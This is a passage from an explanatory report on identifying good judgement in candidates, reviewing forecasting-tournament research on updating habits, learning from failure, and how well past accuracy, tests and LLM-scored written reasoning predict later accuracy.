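Forecasters who updated often were no more accurate than others on their first forecasts. On their last forecasts, those who updated one standard deviation more often than average scored 0.18 standard deviations better. Forecasters whose updates were one standard deviation smaller than average scored 0.12 standard deviations better on their first forecasts, but only 0.04 better on their last.

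Only frequent updating is a sign of error-correction, because small steps are mainly a sign that a person was nearly right from the start. If the evidence supports an estimate of 10%, someone who begins at 12% has little to change, while someone who begins at 60% has to move a long way to become equally accurate. A large step is therefore often a sign of an earlier error, even when it improves the estimate.

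The best results came from people who did both. Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters at the median for frequency and magnitude, then broke down each group's Brier score on other questions:

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score (0 to 2) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
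| Large, frequent changes | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Most of the gap between the best and worst groups is in discrimination, which an employer can't improve afterwards by adjusting someone's numbers.

Frequent updaters also knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness, whereas people who updated in small steps did better on tests of abstract reasoning.

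Most forecasters would not have become more accurate by changing their forecasts less. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. With changes 30% smaller, the forecaster in the example would have gone from 25% to 39% and then to 14%. Shrinking the changes made people's last forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while enlarging the changes by 20% to 30% made those forecasts 0.3% more accurate. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. An employer can use small changes to identify good forecasters, but telling a poor forecaster to make smaller changes would probably make her less accurate.

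### What an hour of training changed

At the start of each season, the project randomly assigned about half of its new forecasters to a course that took about an hour. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to combine several sources, and to revise their estimates when they learnt something new. It did not tell them to make small changes. In each of the four seasons, trained forecasters were roughly 8% to 10% more accurate than untrained ones.

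Trained forecasters also changed their forecasts by less at a time, an average of 19 points compared with 22 for untrained forecasters. They made more forecasts per question, 2.2 compared with 1.9, although that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that training improves accuracy and makes people's steps smaller, because chance decided who took the course. It is weaker evidence that the smaller steps caused the improvement, because nobody randomly assigned the size of the steps. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the gain in accuracy (confidence interval 9% to 55%) and more frequent updates for 17% (−2% to 35%). The 29% estimate is reliable only if nothing else affected both the steps and the accuracy, and the advice about similar past events could easily have affected both. A forecaster who starts from how often leaders like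 Assad lose power will make a better first estimate, so she will be more accurate and will also have less to change later.

The analysis also left out forecasters who had updated on fewer than ten questions. If training made people more likely to update, it may have changed who qualified, making the trained and untrained groups less comparable.

A company could use the result without knowing exactly how the course worked. A course this short costs little compared with a bad appointment, so the company could give it to whoever it appoints.

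### Effort, late news and sudden events

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said that people who are right a lot often change their minds. The tournament results support him, but frequent updating might reflect hard work more than good judgement. Frequent updaters logged in more often, answered more questions and clicked on more links to news stories. The volunteers chose how much time to spend, so a habit that distinguished the keenest of them might not distinguish the best executive in a group who all work hard.

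Effort seems to explain part of the link between frequent updating and accuracy, but not all effort helped. Re-entering an old forecast takes effort too, yet people who did it often were slightly less accurate. The number of questions people attempted was unrelated to their average accuracy. Forecasters who made small updates did not log in more often or read more of the linked news than others, so effort probably does not explain their advantage. An employer may also value someone who keeps checking an old decision without being told to.

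Late information is a more serious problem for the comparison of first and last forecasts. Frequent updaters usually make their last forecasts closer to the deadline, when the answer is easier to see, so the accuracy of those forecasts is weaker evidence of good judgement. Atanasov and colleagues therefore also compared individual forecasts while adjusting for timing. Frequent updaters were still more accurate, by about 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.08 after also adjusting for the size of their updates. But forecasts improved by 0.73 standard deviations between the opening and closing of a question, so the timing of a forecast seems to matter much more than whether the forecaster updates often.

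Large revisions are sometimes right. If an analyst gives a bank a 5% chance of failing this year and the regulator closes it the next morning, she should go straight to 100%. Sport and drug trials often produce such sudden news, and Atanasov and colleagues accept that their results may not apply there. World politics was calmer, at least in the tournament, where 77% of the questions that had "no change" as a possible answer ended that way.

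To check whether this mattered, they separated the questions about events that could have happened by a deadline but didn't from all the others. On the other questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was only about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. The link between how often forecasters updated and their accuracy was nearly as strong as before. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of these questions, so the comparison is rough. It is still a reason not to mark down a candidate for one large change of mind without looking at what she had just learnt.

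These habits are easy to fake. If candidates know that the board counts revisions, they can make trivial changes, such as moving an estimate from 40% to 41% on Monday and back on Friday. The tournament did not reward anyone for updating, which is partly why the habit was informative. The board would do better to watch revisions without announcing that it will count them, and to use them mainly for candidates who have no scored record yet, since revisions add less information when there is one.

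### When a forecast keeps moving the same way

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a president will leave office within a year at 20%, then lowers it a little every month until it reaches zero. She may appear slow to change her mind, because anyone watching could have predicted her next change. If she knew she would soon believe 10%, she should have said 10% at the start.

But a good forecast only has to equal the average of what the forecaster expects to believe later. It doesn't have to be equally likely to rise or fall. If the president is equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that he leaves in the first month is about 1.8%. If he stays, the forecaster should lower her estimate to about 18.5%, because there is one month less in which he could go. Her expected forecast after a month is therefore:

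0.018 × 100% + 0.982 × 18.5% ≈ 20%

She is right to start at 20%, even though she will lower her forecast 98% of the time, because the many small reductions balance the rare jump to 100%.

A forecast can also drift upwards without any deadline. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election should expect that the next piece of evidence will probably favour that candidate. There might be a 70% chance that the next poll raises the forecaster's estimate to 66% and a 30% chance that it lowers it to 46%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 60%, so a series of rises doesn't mean the forecaster was ignoring the evidence.

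Deadlines also make the number of revisions harder to interpret. They mattered for 92% of the tournament questions, so a forecaster could make many small, sensible changes just by allowing for the time that had passed. That takes much less insight than noticing, for example, that a government has lost the support of its army.

Some people do update too slowly, and this shows up in their calibration. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance late in a question's forecasting period happen 85% of the time, and events she gives a 30% chance happen 15% of the time, she isn't adjusting her forecasts enough. An evaluator needs many questions to see this.

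A different calculation can detect people who change their forecasts too much. If a forecaster uses evidence perfectly, the squared changes in her forecast, including the last jump to 0% or 100% when the answer is known, should on average add up to p(1 − p), where p is her first estimate. In the Assad example, p(1 − p) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. Assad was still president at the deadline, so the forecast ends at zero, and the squared changes add up to 0.20² + 0.36² + 0.09² = 0.18, almost exactly the expected total. Someone who went from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, 90% and 50%, before the event happened, would have a total of 0.91, compared with an expected 0.25.

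The rule holds only on average, so a single forecast is weak evidence. Over all their questions, forecasters who took small steps exceeded the standard by just 0.006, and those who took large steps by 0.074. This is compatible with the finding that most people's last forecasts would have improved with larger steps, because both can happen to a person who starts out far too confident. If she says 5% when she should say 30%, and later moves to 20%, she has moved more than her first estimate implied she would need to, but still not far enough.

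### Excuses for failed forecasts

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock studied how much experts change their minds after learning how events turned out. He asked them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. From the answers he could work out how much they should change their minds afterwards. Experts who turned out to be wrong tended to change their minds much less than their earlier answers required.

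They usually had a reason. Tetlock collected the main ones, and each can be fair in some circumstances:

| Excuse | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast were never met | She stated the conditions beforehand |
| Something nobody could have foreseen got in the way | Her probability left room for surprises |
| It nearly happened | Independent evidence shows that it was close |
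| It will still happen, only later | She accepts the miss and gives a new date |
| Politics is too unpredictable | Her later forecasts are more cautious |
| It was the right mistake to make | She said beforehand that the opposite error would be worse |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | She gave a probability, and her record is well calibrated |

An evaluator can learn more from asking a candidate about a forecast that came true than about one that failed, because people seldom say that their successful forecasts were nearly wrong. When Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4% in 1995, anyone who had forecast independence could truthfully say that it nearly happened, and anyone who had forecast that Quebec would stay could equally say that they were nearly wrong. A candidate who explains how a correct forecast could easily have failed is probably applying the same standard to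 their successes and failures.

Psychologists have a general explanation for this one-sidedness, called attribution theory. KC, Staats and Gino, in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, summarise it as a tendency to explain one's own failures by luck or circumstances and other people's by a lack of effort or ability. With successes, people tend to credit their own to effort or ability and other people's to luck or circumstances. People who blame circumstances for a failure have less reason to look for something to change, so even a partly true excuse can prevent learning.

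Still, this research doesn't establish how much credit a board should give someone for admitting a mistake. Tetlock's foxes, the experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, were more accurate than the others and changed their minds more readily. But this difference between groups doesn't show that a person who admits more mistakes than her colleagues will be more accurate next year. Admissions are also harder to count than revisions. People who make more mistakes have more to admit, so a very good forecaster may admit few.

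Whether people admit mistakes also depends on their workplace. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) recounts that Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations handle failure, asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share people treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. In such a company, even someone with excellent judgement may keep quiet about mistakes. Job interviews create the opposite incentive, because candidates know that a well-told story about a mistake will help them.

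### Rockets, surgeons and a statistical trap

Changing a faulty method is the most valuable kind of error-correction because it can improve every later decision. It is also the hardest kind to observe, so researchers usually look for it indirectly, by checking whether performance improves after a failure.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets and satellites learnt more from failed launches than from successful ones. Knowledge gained from success also faded faster, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). One plausible explanation is that a failed launch is hard to hide. When a rocket explodes, engineers have to find out why, but a weak part may go unnoticed if the launch succeeds.

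KC and colleagues found something quite different among individual surgeons. They studied 6,516 heart-bypass operations that 71 surgeons in Massachusetts performed between 1999 and 2009 using a new technique in which the heart keeps beating. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, as about 3% did. The analysis adjusted for the patients' health, the hospital, the date and lasting differences between surgeons.

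After each death among a surgeon's own patients, the odds that a later patient would die were about 19% higher. Each successful operation lowered the odds by about 0.7%, so 100 successes roughly halved them. Surgeons did seem to learn from their colleagues' failures. Each death under another surgeon at the same hospital lowered the odds by about 3.5%, though this result is only weakly distinguishable from chance. Surgeons with more past successes also did better after their own failures.

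KC and colleagues think that attribution theory explains the pattern, because surgeons may blame bad luck for their own patients' deaths and poor technique for their colleagues', but the study didn't measure what the surgeons thought. A surgeon whose eyesight or health was getting worse would also have a series of deaths, and the earlier ones would seem to have led to the later ones. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and how ill the next patients were, so harder cases are a less likely explanation, but they could not rule out changes that the records don't show.

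Both results could be true. KC and colleagues suggest that an organisation might dismiss the managers responsible for a failed launch, while those who stay learn from watching. The organisation would then improve even though the people who made the mistake had learnt nothing. For a board, this means a company's recovery after a disaster isn't evidence that the executive who caused it has changed.

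Both studies, however, used a statistical method that can find learning where there is none. The method estimates how the chance of failure depends on the numbers of past successes and past failures together. Bennett and Snyder tried it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In the series they show, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points. That is impossible when the chance is only 1%, but the result was statistically significant. In their simulations, such false results appeared about half the time instead of the expected 5%.

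This happens because each run of successes ends in a failure. For example, the attempts that come after exactly two failures are a run of successes followed by the third failure. That failure comes when the number of past successes is highest, so successes appear to make failure more likely. The count of failures then rises to three and a new run of successes begins, so the extra failure appears to have made the next attempts safer.

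This error could have produced or exaggerated the rocket result. Bennett and Snyder didn't repeat the rocket study, and they say other adjustments in an analysis may weaken the error, so Madsen and Desai could still be right. The error can't easily explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. But it makes the significance tests in both studies less trustworthy.

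Bennett and Snyder then used a safer method on liver transplants, comparing the few operations after a death with those after a success. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a death made another one more likely. Their criticism seems to have lasted, as the paper won the award announced in Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026). The award committee called the flaw fundamental and said many researchers use the faulty method. It considered interviews and direct observation more informative on this question than the large statistical studies that had ignored the problem.

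A Harvard investigation found that Francesca Gino, one of the surgeon study's three authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In July 2026 the title on the publisher's page for *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* had no retraction label, but that doesn't prove the data are sound. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, but it publishes their answers without checking them.

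The main result doesn't depend on this study alone. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, also studied heart surgeons and found that recent failures harmed performance, though less when surgeons worked with familiar colleagues. This suggests a cause other than excuses. A surgeon who has just lost a patient may be shaken, and people she knows may be able to help. Someone who has been through a serious failure isn't necessarily wiser for it, and just afterwards may be a bad time to give her another difficult decision.

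### Telling correction from other changes of mind

People change their minds for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Their views may drift without their noticing. They may adopt whichever opinion helps their career, or announce a change to please critics and carry on as before. A board that gives credit for changing one's mind has to distinguish these changes from real correction.

Forecasts with probabilities allow the most direct check, which is whether the new estimate was better than the old one. Suppose a person moves from a to b, when the evidence justified only a share k of that step. The expected improvement in her Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale, is:

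(2k − 1) × (b − a)²

If she made 40 revisions of 20 points each, (b − a)² is 0.04. Her average score on those questions should improve by 0.04 if every revision was the right size (k = 1), stay the same if each was twice as large as it should have been (k = 0.5), and get worse by 0.04 if she had no good reason to revise (k = 0). With 40 revisions on unrelated questions, the margin of error is about ±0.06, which is small enough to distinguish useful revisions from worthless ones but too large to show whether they were exactly the right size.

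Nearly everyone's forecasts improve as a deadline approaches, so the board should also compare her with other people who revised forecasts on the same questions over the same period. If their scores improved by 0.07 and hers by 0.04, she was only catching up with news everyone had read.

Most changes of mind outside tournaments come without probabilities. The evaluator then has to rely on dates, motives and later behaviour.

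The best way to tell correction from drift is to check dates. A person who has corrected an error can usually say what she learnt and when, and her notes or emails from the time should agree. If she says a report in March persuaded her, but she was already arguing for the new view in January, the report wasn't the reason. Someone whose views have drifted may not remember ever holding the old one. That isn't a failing, but it means she can't have learnt anything from giving it up.

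Opportunism is easier to see over several changes than in one. Suppose an executive changed her mind on eight important questions in ten years, and every time the new view suited her employer at that moment. If the evidence was equally likely to point either way, the chance of this is one in 256. The evidence may have favoured the employer more often than that, so the calculation doesn't prove opportunism. But the board should look for at least one change that lost her something, such as a bonus, an ally or a project she had started. Such a change is better evidence of honesty, although it can still be a mistake.

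The board can recognise public relations by ignoring what the person said and looking at what she did next. Politicians who change position like to say that their views have "evolved", and Atanasov and colleagues suggest this is because they expect voters to prefer gradual change. Small changes can also be for show in business. Atanasov and colleagues discuss a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues in which experts adjusted their companies' statistical forecasts. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, but small ones made them worse, perhaps because people made them mainly to show that they were paying attention. The same caution applies when an organisation announces that it has reversed a policy, as AI companies sometimes do.

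Suppose the candidate with 25 years of experience tells the board about an acquisition that failed because the target company's managers left. She says that she now always finds out before a purchase whether the managers will stay. The board can ask for the papers from the next three deals she worked on. If they contain interviews with the managers, and one deal fell through because of what the managers said, her method changed. If she first mentions this check in her job application, it probably didn't.

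The board should also ask whether the change was justified, since a careful buyer will sometimes lose a company's managers through bad luck. It would be a good sign if she had reviewed all 12 of her acquisitions, including the successful ones, and checked how often the managers left and what happened when they did. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, but she would at least have looked for evidence that her new rule was wrong.

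The candidate with 300 forecasts has an easier task, because her file contains the dates, the old estimates and the new ones. If she wrote after a bad year that she had been overconfident about elections, the board can compare her election forecasts before and after. Suppose that events she had rated 90% likely happened 70% of the time before the note and 88% of the time after it. With 50 such forecasts in each period, a difference this large would arise by luck only about 3% of the time. But she wrote the note because the first period had gone badly, so regression to the mean makes some improvement likely even if she had learned nothing. The board should give more weight to how close the later figure is to 90% than to the size of the improvement.

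## The indicators compared on the same forecasters

The evidence on experience, accuracy and updating comes mostly from different groups of people, so the three are hard to rank. The correlation is 0.07 for experience among employees and 0.45 for the size of updates among volunteer forecasters, partly because the people, tasks and measures of success differ. A fairer comparison measures several indicators in the same people and checks them against the same outcomes.

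Atanasov and Himmelstein collected more than 40 measures of forecasting skill from over 20 papers. They sorted the measures into five families, roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. accuracy on earlier questions
2. agreement with other forecasters
3. behaviour, such as updating
4. tests of reasoning, thinking style and personality
5. expertise, including subject knowledge, degrees and other résumé items

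For the agreement measures, an organiser scores each forecast against the group's average forecast instead of the outcome. This gives a result the same day, but it penalises anyone who is right when the group is wrong. The order of the families is only approximate, because Atanasov and Himmelstein did not try to average results from papers with such different designs.

### Test scores and a growing record

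In 2017 IARPA launched a second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups looked for ways to combine human judgement with computer models. One group, SAGE, gave people a set of tests before they made any forecasts, so its researchers could see how useful the test scores remained as each person's record grew.

The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions about world events, open for an average of 68 days. SAGE analysed 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. Their tests took about 51 minutes and covered number series, numeracy, word problems with a tempting wrong answer, open-mindedness and political knowledge. In the second season, in 2019, 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk took a shorter set of tests and forecast on 398 questions.

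The table shows how strongly each indicator correlated with accuracy. Positive numbers mean that people with higher values tended to be more accurate. The table gives ranges because the researchers scored accuracy in three ways.

| Indicator | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the earlier half of the questions | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
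| Education | 0.13 to 0.17 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Political knowledge | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Age | −0.10 to −0.05 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Age was almost useless for predicting accuracy. Even at a correlation of −0.10, the older of two volunteers would be more accurate about 47% of the time. Education helped predict accuracy among the volunteers but not among the paid workers, perhaps because only 11% of the workers had a bachelor's degree.

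Past accuracy was a better guide in the second season, when people answered an average of 55 questions, compared with 14 in the first. With about 27 questions in each half, the formula based on the Good Judgment Project predicts a reliability of about 0.6, close to what SAGE found.

The researchers then ordered the questions by closing date. For the volunteers, they used accuracy on the first 10 questions, then the first 20, and so on up to 80, to predict accuracy on the remaining 108. Before any questions had closed, they could use only the test scores and facts such as age and education. Once 20 had closed, past performance was the better predictor, and the same was true in the second season.

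Not everyone had answered all 20 questions by then. The volunteers chose which ones to attempt, and the paid workers had made only nine forecasts each on average. Even a very short record can therefore be more informative than a test of general reasoning, at least when people differ as much as these did.

The tests also added nothing to a longer record. In a final check on questions that the researchers had kept aside, the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy were:

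| Information used | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

A reasoning test would probably add little to what a board knows about the accuracy of a candidate with 300 scored forecasts, but it could help the board assess a candidate with no record.

### How much updating adds to a record

SAGE's measure of past performance included how many forecasts people had made and how accurate those forecasts were. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts was the better predictor until about 40 questions had closed. After that, estimated skill was better, though the number of forecasts was still useful.

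The number of forecasts partly measures updating. The analysis counted different questions separately, so the total mainly showed how often people returned to questions they had already answered. An organiser knows this number exactly from the start, whereas accuracy on a few questions is mostly luck. This may be why the number was more useful early on.

Among the paid workers, estimated skill was the better predictor as soon as any questions had closed. They had to make at least five forecasts in every session to earn their pay, so they probably differed less in effort than the volunteers. Finalists for a senior post may also differ less in effort than the volunteers did.

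In the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and colleagues also found that forecasters' updating habits slightly improve predictions of their accuracy when their past accuracy is already known. The correlations in the study may explain why the gain is small. Accuracy on other questions correlated at 0.75 with past accuracy and at 0.45 with the size of updates. If small updates predict later accuracy only because they are a sign of skill, combining the two indicators would raise the correlation from 0.75 to just 0.76, because past accuracy already provides most of the information about skill that update size does.

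With a record of ten questions, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.51 to 0.60. This is a generous estimate, because it assumes the evaluator has seen enough updates to know the person's usual step size well. Even so, updating is most useful when the record is short.

### How an item response model estimates skill

SAGE's simplest measure of skill compared each person's accuracy with that of everyone else who answered the same question. It did not account for when people made their forecasts. Someone who forecasts an election the night before will usually score better than someone who forecast it two months earlier, even if the earlier forecast took more skill.

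An item response model, which SAGE borrowed from the design of exams, can correct for this. In words, it assumes that:

accuracy of a forecast = ease of the question at that moment + (sharpness of the question × skill of the forecaster) + chance

A question's ease rises as its deadline approaches, more for some questions than for others. Sharpness is how well a question separates good forecasters from poor ones. A computer finds the values for questions and people that best fit all the forecasts.

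Suppose one question has a sharpness of 2 and another 0.5. If Anna's skill is one unit higher than Ben's, she should be two units more accurate on the first question but only half a unit more accurate on the second. Chance can easily hide the smaller difference, so the model gives the first question more weight when it estimates their skill.

Once 80 questions had closed, predictions that used this model accounted for 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy between volunteers on later questions. Those that used the simplest measure accounted for 34%. A third method, which adjusted for timing and difficulty but treated all questions as equally good at separating better forecasters from worse ones, accounted for 41%.

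On the questions held back for the final check, however, the item response model was not clearly better than the third method, and both did better than the simplest measure. The third method also runs in seconds, while the item response model can take an hour or more. An employer who scores candidates' forecasts can therefore get most of the benefit by recording the date of each forecast and comparing it with others made at about the same time.

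### Accuracy, updating and written reasoning

Most organisations have no scored forecasts from their staff, but they do have memos and reports in which people explain their judgements. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such texts reveal who judges well, using explanations that Good Judgment Project forecasters had written alongside their probabilities.

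GPT-4o, a language model, scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns of reasoning, depending on how clearly the pattern was present. The patterns included using statistics or similar past cases, and reducing a complicated situation to a simple story. A statistical formula combined the points into a single score. In the comparison with other indicators, the researchers fitted this formula to one season and applied it to the next.

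They made the comparison for three pairs of seasons, with 270, 209 and 511 forecasters. The average correlations were:

| Indicator | Season it came from | With a person's accuracy over the season | With the accuracy of a single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Previous | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | Same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Quality of written reasoning | Same | 0.55 | 0.16 |
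| Number of forecasts per question | Same | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Word count | Same | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In the last column, the figures for written reasoning and word count refer to the explanation of that particular forecast, and the rest describe the forecaster's general record or habits.

Accuracy last season correlates at 0.70 with accuracy this season, so whichever of two forecasters was more accurate last season is also more accurate this season about 75% of the time. Smaller updates correlate with accuracy at 0.57, so the forecaster who makes smaller updates is more accurate about 69% of the time.

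Past accuracy was the best predictor even though the other indicators had an advantage. Past accuracy was measured on different questions in an earlier season, and forecasters may have lost interest or become busier since then. The updates and explanations came from the same season as the accuracy they were supposed to predict, and often from the same questions. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, later lowers it to 10%, and the event doesn't happen, her early mistake causes both the large update and the poor score.

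The scoring also rewarded frequent updating directly, because each forecast counted every day until the forecaster replaced it. When Atanasov and colleagues measured updating and accuracy on different questions, they found weaker correlations of 0.45 for update size and 0.32 for update frequency.

However, all the figures for people's accuracy over a season may be somewhat too high. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's average score by the share of the season's questions they had answered. This treats unanswered questions as average performances and stops someone with a few lucky answers from coming top, but it also makes the score partly a measure of diligence.

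Suppose everyone in a group is equally skilled and scores 0.4 standard deviations better than the average forecaster. Half of them answer 90% of the questions every season, and the other half answer 30%. Their adjusted scores would be 0.36 and 0.12 in both seasons. Last season's scores would then predict this season's perfectly, even though they are all equally skilled. The number of forecasts per question may look more predictive for a similar reason, because keen people tend to answer more questions and return to them more often.

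The size of this effect is unclear. In a separate analysis without the adjustment, the correlation for written reasoning was 0.51 instead of 0.55, but that analysis covered a different set of forecasters. The superforecasters' teamwork may also have raised the figure for past accuracy.

### Why single forecasts are so hard to predict

None of the indicators in the comparison had an average correlation above 0.16 with the accuracy of a single forecast. At that level, the better explained of two forecasts is the more accurate one about 55% of the time. In other parts of the study, correlations for written reasoning reached 0.19 to 0.23, which is still low.

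The main reason is luck, and the earlier estimates of reliability suggest how much it limits prediction. If differences in skill account for about 5% of the variance in scores on one question, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with those scores at only √0.05, or about 0.22. A score for written reasoning could in principle correlate more strongly, because an explanation may contain a mistake that affects only that forecast.

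The same indicator can be useful for choosing a person and nearly useless for deciding whether to trust one memo. A board that appoints someone for several years relies on her average accuracy over many decisions, which is much easier to predict than her accuracy on any one of them. If the post involves only one or two very large decisions, picking the better judge is still a good choice, but luck may affect the result more than her judgement does.

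### What human readers reward

A board would normally read candidates' explanations itself instead of having a language model score them. In the last season of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing the probabilities. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the language model's scores for 5,190 explanations.

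The average human rating of an explanation correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. Readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations (a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost no relation to accuracy.

The readers rightly preferred facts to vague generalities and gave lower ratings to explanations based on gut feeling, which fits the data on accuracy. But they almost entirely ignored extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the other patterns were taken into account. They also often disagreed with each other, and the average correlation between two readers' ratings was 0.33.

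Human readers did better in a later experiment, which covered 42,809 explanations and used questions that closed in summer 2025. Their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly higher than the language model's 0.16. When the researchers averaged the scores for each forecaster, the language model's correlation was again higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the human readers. Longer explanations still received higher ratings.

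If a board asks its candidates for a written analysis, it should set a word limit, have several people rate each text separately, and use the ratings mainly to rule people out. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the original project's forecasters into nine equal groups by the language model's score, average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third highest to the highest.

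Candidates can also use a language model to write an explanation with all the right patterns. Memos they wrote for earlier decisions, before they knew anyone would score them, are probably better evidence.

### What a one-hour test can predict

Tests designed for forecasting seem to work better than SAGE's general ones. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with questions about real future events. In one task, people must recognise that a 9 in 100 chance is smaller than a 1 in 10 chance, even though nine is more than one. In another, they revise a probability when they get new evidence. Himmelstein and colleagues found that such specialised abilities helped predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

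The test takes an hour to complete, but the full result takes longer, because the forecasting questions need a month or more to resolve.

Himmelstein and colleagues report that the test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. This doesn't mean that someone with a high score will be right 75% of the time, or that 75% of events are predictable. If the relation is linear, the correlation between test scores and accuracy is about 0.87.

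That is higher than the 0.70 for a whole season's record in the study by Karvetski and colleagues, which would be surprising if both figures measured the same thing. The 75% probably refers to people's underlying skill, after a statistical model has removed much of the effect of chance. On yes-or-no questions like those in the Good Judgment Project, even a perfect measure of skill could explain only about 75% of the variance in scores from 56 questions, because the rest is luck. Numerical forecasts can carry more information than yes-or-no ones, but an hour-long test is unlikely to measure skill perfectly.

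Earlier figures were lower, at more than 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.77 and 0.63. The gap suggests that the forecasting questions add a good deal to the test's predictive power, so the test is partly a short track record.

An employer may be able to shorten the reasoning part. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used data from the same project, first from 170 people recruited on Facebook and then from more than 1,000 others. They chose each person's next task with an item response model. Someone who has failed two easy tasks will probably fail a hard one too, so giving it to her would reveal little. In the second group, scores on the selected tasks were strongly related to people's accuracy.

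The Forecasting Proficiency Test is better at finding weak forecasters than at picking out the very best. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored in the top quarter, so an employer who considered only that quarter would miss the other third. If 1,000 people took the test and 20 of them were as good as superforecasters, about 13 of the 20 would be in the top 250. They would make up about 5% of that group, compared with 2% of all test-takers.

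The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But superforecasters earned their title by following questions for months, and a one-hour test gives them little chance to show that ability.

### Choosing between the indicators

Neither SAGE nor Karvetski and colleagues included years of professional experience in these comparisons, so their results don't directly show whether experience would improve predictions based on a scored record. Age was the closest substitute, and it predicted almost nothing. Experience's low rank therefore depends mainly on studies of other people in other jobs.

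The table brings together the main indicators. The correlations come from different samples and scoring methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Indicator | What an evaluator needs | Correlation with a person's accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Dozens of scored forecasts | 0.36 to 0.75 | Slow to collect, and few candidates have a record |
| Small updates | Repeated forecasts on open questions | 0.45 to 0.57 | Can count against a justified large change of mind |
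| Frequent updates | Repeated forecasts on open questions | 0.32 to 0.52 | Partly measures effort, and easy to fake |
| Written reasoning scored by a language model | Several written explanations | 0.46 to 0.55 | Says little about who is best, and candidates can imitate it |
| Written reasoning rated by people | Several explanations and several readers | 0.33 to 0.40 | Readers reward length |
| Forecasting Proficiency Test | One hour, plus a month or more for the full result | About 0.87, probably after removing much of the effect of chance | Misses some of the best forecasters |
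| General reasoning tests | Up to an hour | 0.20 to 0.30 | Add almost nothing to a scored record |
| Age | A date of birth | −0.10 to 0.06 | Almost no information |
| Years of experience | A CV | 0.07, with job performance instead of forecasting accuracy | Says little once people are past their first years in a job |

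## From short forecasts to rare and high-stakes decisions

A forecaster's past accuracy is the best predictor of her later accuracy, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from questions that closed within months. Someone who runs a company or a ministry also has to judge what will happen over ten or twenty years, sometimes in a field that changes completely within two, and then act on that judgement, which forecasters in tournaments don't have to do. Researchers have studied how well forecasting skill carries over to these conditions, but with far fewer people and questions than the Good Judgment Project had.

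### Forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Very few forecasts from decades ago can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked at old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to grade. Others may depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more.

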